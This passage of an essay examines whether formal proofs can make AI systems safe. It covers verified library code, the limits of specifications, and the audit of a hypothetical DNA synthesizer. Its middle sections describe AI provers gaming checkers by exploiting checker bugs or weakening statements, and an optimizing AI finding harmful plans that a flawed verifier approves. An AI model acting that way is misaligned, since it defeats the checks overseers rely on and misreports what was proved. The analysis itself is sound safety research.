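Errors in what a theorem states can also occur in AI safety proofs, and would probably be more common there than in protocol proofs. A TLS message is a string of bytes in a published format, so a theorem can cover every possible message. Researchers also largely agree on what the attacker can do, and they have learned from attacks like Lowe's what to add to that model. Even so, the TLS 1.3 proofs missed the case of a machine that talks to itself. Harm has no such format, and Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague predicate because people disagree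 about borderline cases. Protocol designers could also learn from failures that did limited damage, whereas the proposals for AI safety proofs are meant for systems whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

AI can help write the specification, but it makes mistakes too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an agent that got 89.5% of a set of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean but stated only 60.5% faithfully. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of the version of Raft in etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned more or less the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code.

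How a proof carries over from design to code depends on what the theorem is about. For ordinary software around an AI system, a proof can now cover the compiled program. For a neural network, a theorem that assumes exact arithmetic may fail on a chip that rounds numbers. If the theorem is about effects on the world, there are also sensors, machines and people between the code and those effects.

### Does the record favour the proposals?

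Supporters can reply that machine-checked designs have held up very well. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in three verified systems, and six processor-years of random tests found no bugs in the verified middle part of the CompCert compiler. On this view, the problem with protocols was that too few had machine-checked proofs.

The evidence is good, but all of these systems had to meet requirements that people could specify precisely, such as that machines agree on a log or that a compiled program behaves like its source. Even a precise specification can take a lot of work to get right. The seL4 team wrote theirs fairly quickly, but the first refinement proof then led to hundreds of changes. This contradicts Tolmach and Klaus, who write that the specification took years of expert work before any proof mattered.

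The record therefore supports the narrower proposals, such as a verified firewall. It gives much less support to a proof that a general-purpose AI system does no harm, because nobody has tested a specification of that kind.

Several narrow guarantees, like the barriers that Tegmark and Omohundro propose against bioterrorists, may protect people better than one. But the barriers can share a weakness. If the design software and the synthesizer rely on the same list of dangerous sequences, a virus missing from that list gets past both.

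### Proofs about 123 libraries

The largest recent test of AI-written verification was on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures, a method called fuzzing. Anthropic and Theorem turned such tests into theorems. For a test program *P*, the theorem is:

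for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, *P* exits normally on *x*, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

One example of a memory-safety error is a write outside the memory set aside for some data. An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects to hold at a particular point in the program. Testing could not establish the theorem, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

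EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proofs cover 239 test programs, that the work took a few weeks, and that Rocq's kernel checked the results. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the total at a billion lines. At either length, nobody will read more than a tiny part of them.

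OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. The bugs included logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a separate task, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, meets the format's published standard.

These results have important limits:

- The proofs are about a model of a computer. Each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed memory budget and simulated Linux behaviour, and includes its own copy of the libraries it needs. Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them to another system library, glibc, when the program starts.
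- They cover only what the test programs do. An application may use the same library in a way that no test does.
- Claude could not prove some of the targets, and others needed changes to their code first. An unpatched copy of a changed library does not have the guarantee.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes an attempt to get closer to real deployments by proving a theorem about an x86 program that includes glibc. Comparing two strings takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V library and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to verify. Their theorem assumes that the program runs on one specific processor and that the operating system never refuses certain requests for memory. It also does not rule out a crash before the main part of the program begins.

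A memory-safe program can still behave unsafely. For example, a login program can admit everyone and still exit normally every time. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The theorems can cover some of these rules, such as the rule that compressing and then decompressing a file leaves it unchanged, but only if someone writes a test that asserts them.

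"No crash" means the same thing for every program, so nobody had to specify what each of the 123 libraries was for. This is probably a large part of why the method scaled so well. The zlib proof needed a description of correct behaviour, which a published standard supplied. Anyone trying to prove that an AI system's advice is harmless would have neither a universal rule nor a standard to start from.

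### An AI that searches for gaps in the model

Unlike a library, a capable AI system might, in effect, look for inputs that its proof failed to cover. It would then be like the cheating prover in the flawed SNARG, who could search for an exception and use it.

Suppose one in a million of the plans a verifier would approve is harmful because the world model is wrong about it. An approved plan picked at random is almost certainly safe. But if an AI system compares a million independent approved plans, it has a 63% chance of encountering at least one harmful plan. With ten million plans, the chance is over 99.99%. If the model's error also makes harmful plans look unusually good, the system will tend to choose one, even if it has no goal of causing harm. An error rate measured on ordinary plans can therefore greatly understate the risk.

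Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this problem for specifications, which they say may need to be highly accurate when a system optimizes strongly. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. This helps with the specification, but if the system still pursues some other goal as hard as it can, it doesn't help with errors in the world model.

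A proof can also miss physical changes to the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want guarantees that hold against even a superintelligent adversary, and they describe an attack that shows how hard this is. Someone adds a tiny capacitor to a chip, and a rare instruction charges it a little each time it runs, until the capacitor opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended logic can't rule this out, because the capacitor isn't part of the design. They suggest protected manufacturing and hardware that is easier to inspect, but list both among the unsolved problems.

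Cryptographers face attackers of this kind too, but many researchers look for weaknesses in well-known schemes and publish what they find. A world model built for one AI system might get far less scrutiny. Developers could use other AI systems to search for harmful plans that the verifier would approve. Finding one would be very informative, but finding none would be weak evidence of safety unless the searchers were at least as capable as the system they were testing.

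### When the AI writes the proof

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI system makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a checker can be very small, and cite one written in 300 lines of Python. Both arguments work against honest mistakes, but an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof has a reason to find any route to acceptance, including a bug in the checker. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI, got past both Lean's kernel and an outdated second checker.

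An agent can also weaken the statement it has to prove, which is easier and needs no bug. Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to do this, and they describe a translation error that shows what it can look like. Researchers gave an AI model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the claim into Lean with *x* declared as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise was contradictory and the false claim could be proved.

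Other kinds of checker can fail because they accept something the prover supplies without validating it. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes an audit of Miden VM, a system that lets one computer prove to others that it ran a program correctly. The auditors found that Miden VM failed to validate one such input. A malicious prover could have used this flaw to forge signatures and steal users' money.

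Fixing the statement and axioms in advance and running several checkers, the usual precautions, therefore matter even more when an AI system writes the proof. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, said in an interview with Lorica (*When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026) that two of Lean's checkers now have correctness proofs of their own. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a separate AI system only on mathematics and computer science and having it work only with a theorem prover. Its training would include little about the world it might try to influence, and it would have nothing obvious to gain from another system being certified.

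An auditor could also ask for the log of rejected attempts. A long series of malformed definitions sent straight to the kernel would suggest a search for kernel bugs.

### Auditing a DNA synthesizer

Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens among the useful tasks that don't need a complex specification. The design below is hypothetical but simple enough to audit in full.

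The machine builds a strand of DNA one letter at a time, using the letters A, C, G and T. It stores a list *F* of forbidden words, each *k* letters long, taken from the genomes of known pathogens. Before adding a letter, the controller checks the word that this letter would complete. If the word is in *F*, the controller stops and the machine destroys the strand. The theorem is:

for every order, and every strand *d* that the machine makes, no *k* consecutive letters of *d* form a word in *F*.

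The proof uses the invariant that the strand contains no forbidden word. An empty strand satisfies this. Adding a letter completes at most one new word of length *k*, which the controller has just checked, so no step can put a forbidden word into the strand. A machine-checked proof that the controller's compiled code follows this rule looks feasible with current methods.

A machine that never makes anything also satisfies the theorem, so the buyer should ask for a second proof that the machine completes every order that contains no forbidden word.

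Now suppose that *k* is 7 and that GATTACA is in *F*. Besides pathogens missing from the list and orders placed with other suppliers, the theorem leaves out some less obvious things:

- **The opposite strand.** In double-stranded DNA, A pairs with T and C with G, and the two strands run in opposite directions. The partner of GATTACA is TGTAATC, which carries the same information. The list needs both.
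- **Other spellings.** Cells read genes three letters at a time, and different triplets can stand for the same building block of a protein. GATTAC and GACTAT both stand for aspartic acid followed by tyrosine. A protein with 300 building blocks and three spellings for each has 3³⁰⁰ possible spellings, far too many to list.
- **What happens afterwards.** The theorem is about single strands, and customers can join strands together. Shorter forbidden words would catch more fragments but also block harmless orders. There are only about a million ten-letter words, so a list with 200,000 of them would block almost every long order.

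This specification is less simple than it looks. The theorem is about how a sequence is spelled, but people care about what it does, and sequences with other spellings can do the same thing. To cover every sequence with a dangerous function, the specification would need a model of biology, which the list was meant to avoid. AI tools that design new sequences make this gap more important.

The audit then moves to the trusted base:

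| What the user has to trust | What could go wrong | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The list | It has gaps, or someone changes it | Outside biologists review it, and the machine accepts only signed updates |
| The proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof | Run several current, independent checkers |
| The processor | It behaves differently from the model | Compare single instructions on the real chip with the model |
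| The chemistry | The machine makes a different strand from the one the controller recorded | Sequence samples of the finished DNA |
| The casing | The owner bypasses the controller | Install tamper sensors that erase the keys the machine needs to run |

Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper sensors of this kind, but warn that attackers could trigger them to put machines out of action.

Confidence in the theorem should rise if independent checkers accept the proof, if the proof fails when someone removes the controller's check, and if sequenced samples match the controller's records. It should fall if the proof contains steps admitted without proof, if the definitions changed after the AI system began its search, or if the machine ever makes a strand containing a forbidden word.

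We need other evidence to be confident that the machine prevents misuse. Biosecurity experts with permission to run controlled tests could try to order harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences in forms that the list doesn't contain. If they succeed, the theorem is still true but the protection is inadequate. If several skilled teams fail, we should be more confident in the protection, but only against attackers with similar skills and tools.

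A regulator could therefore accept the theorem as strong evidence that an untampered machine enforces its list. Biologists would have to judge whether the list is good enough, and judge it again whenever the tools for designing sequences improve.
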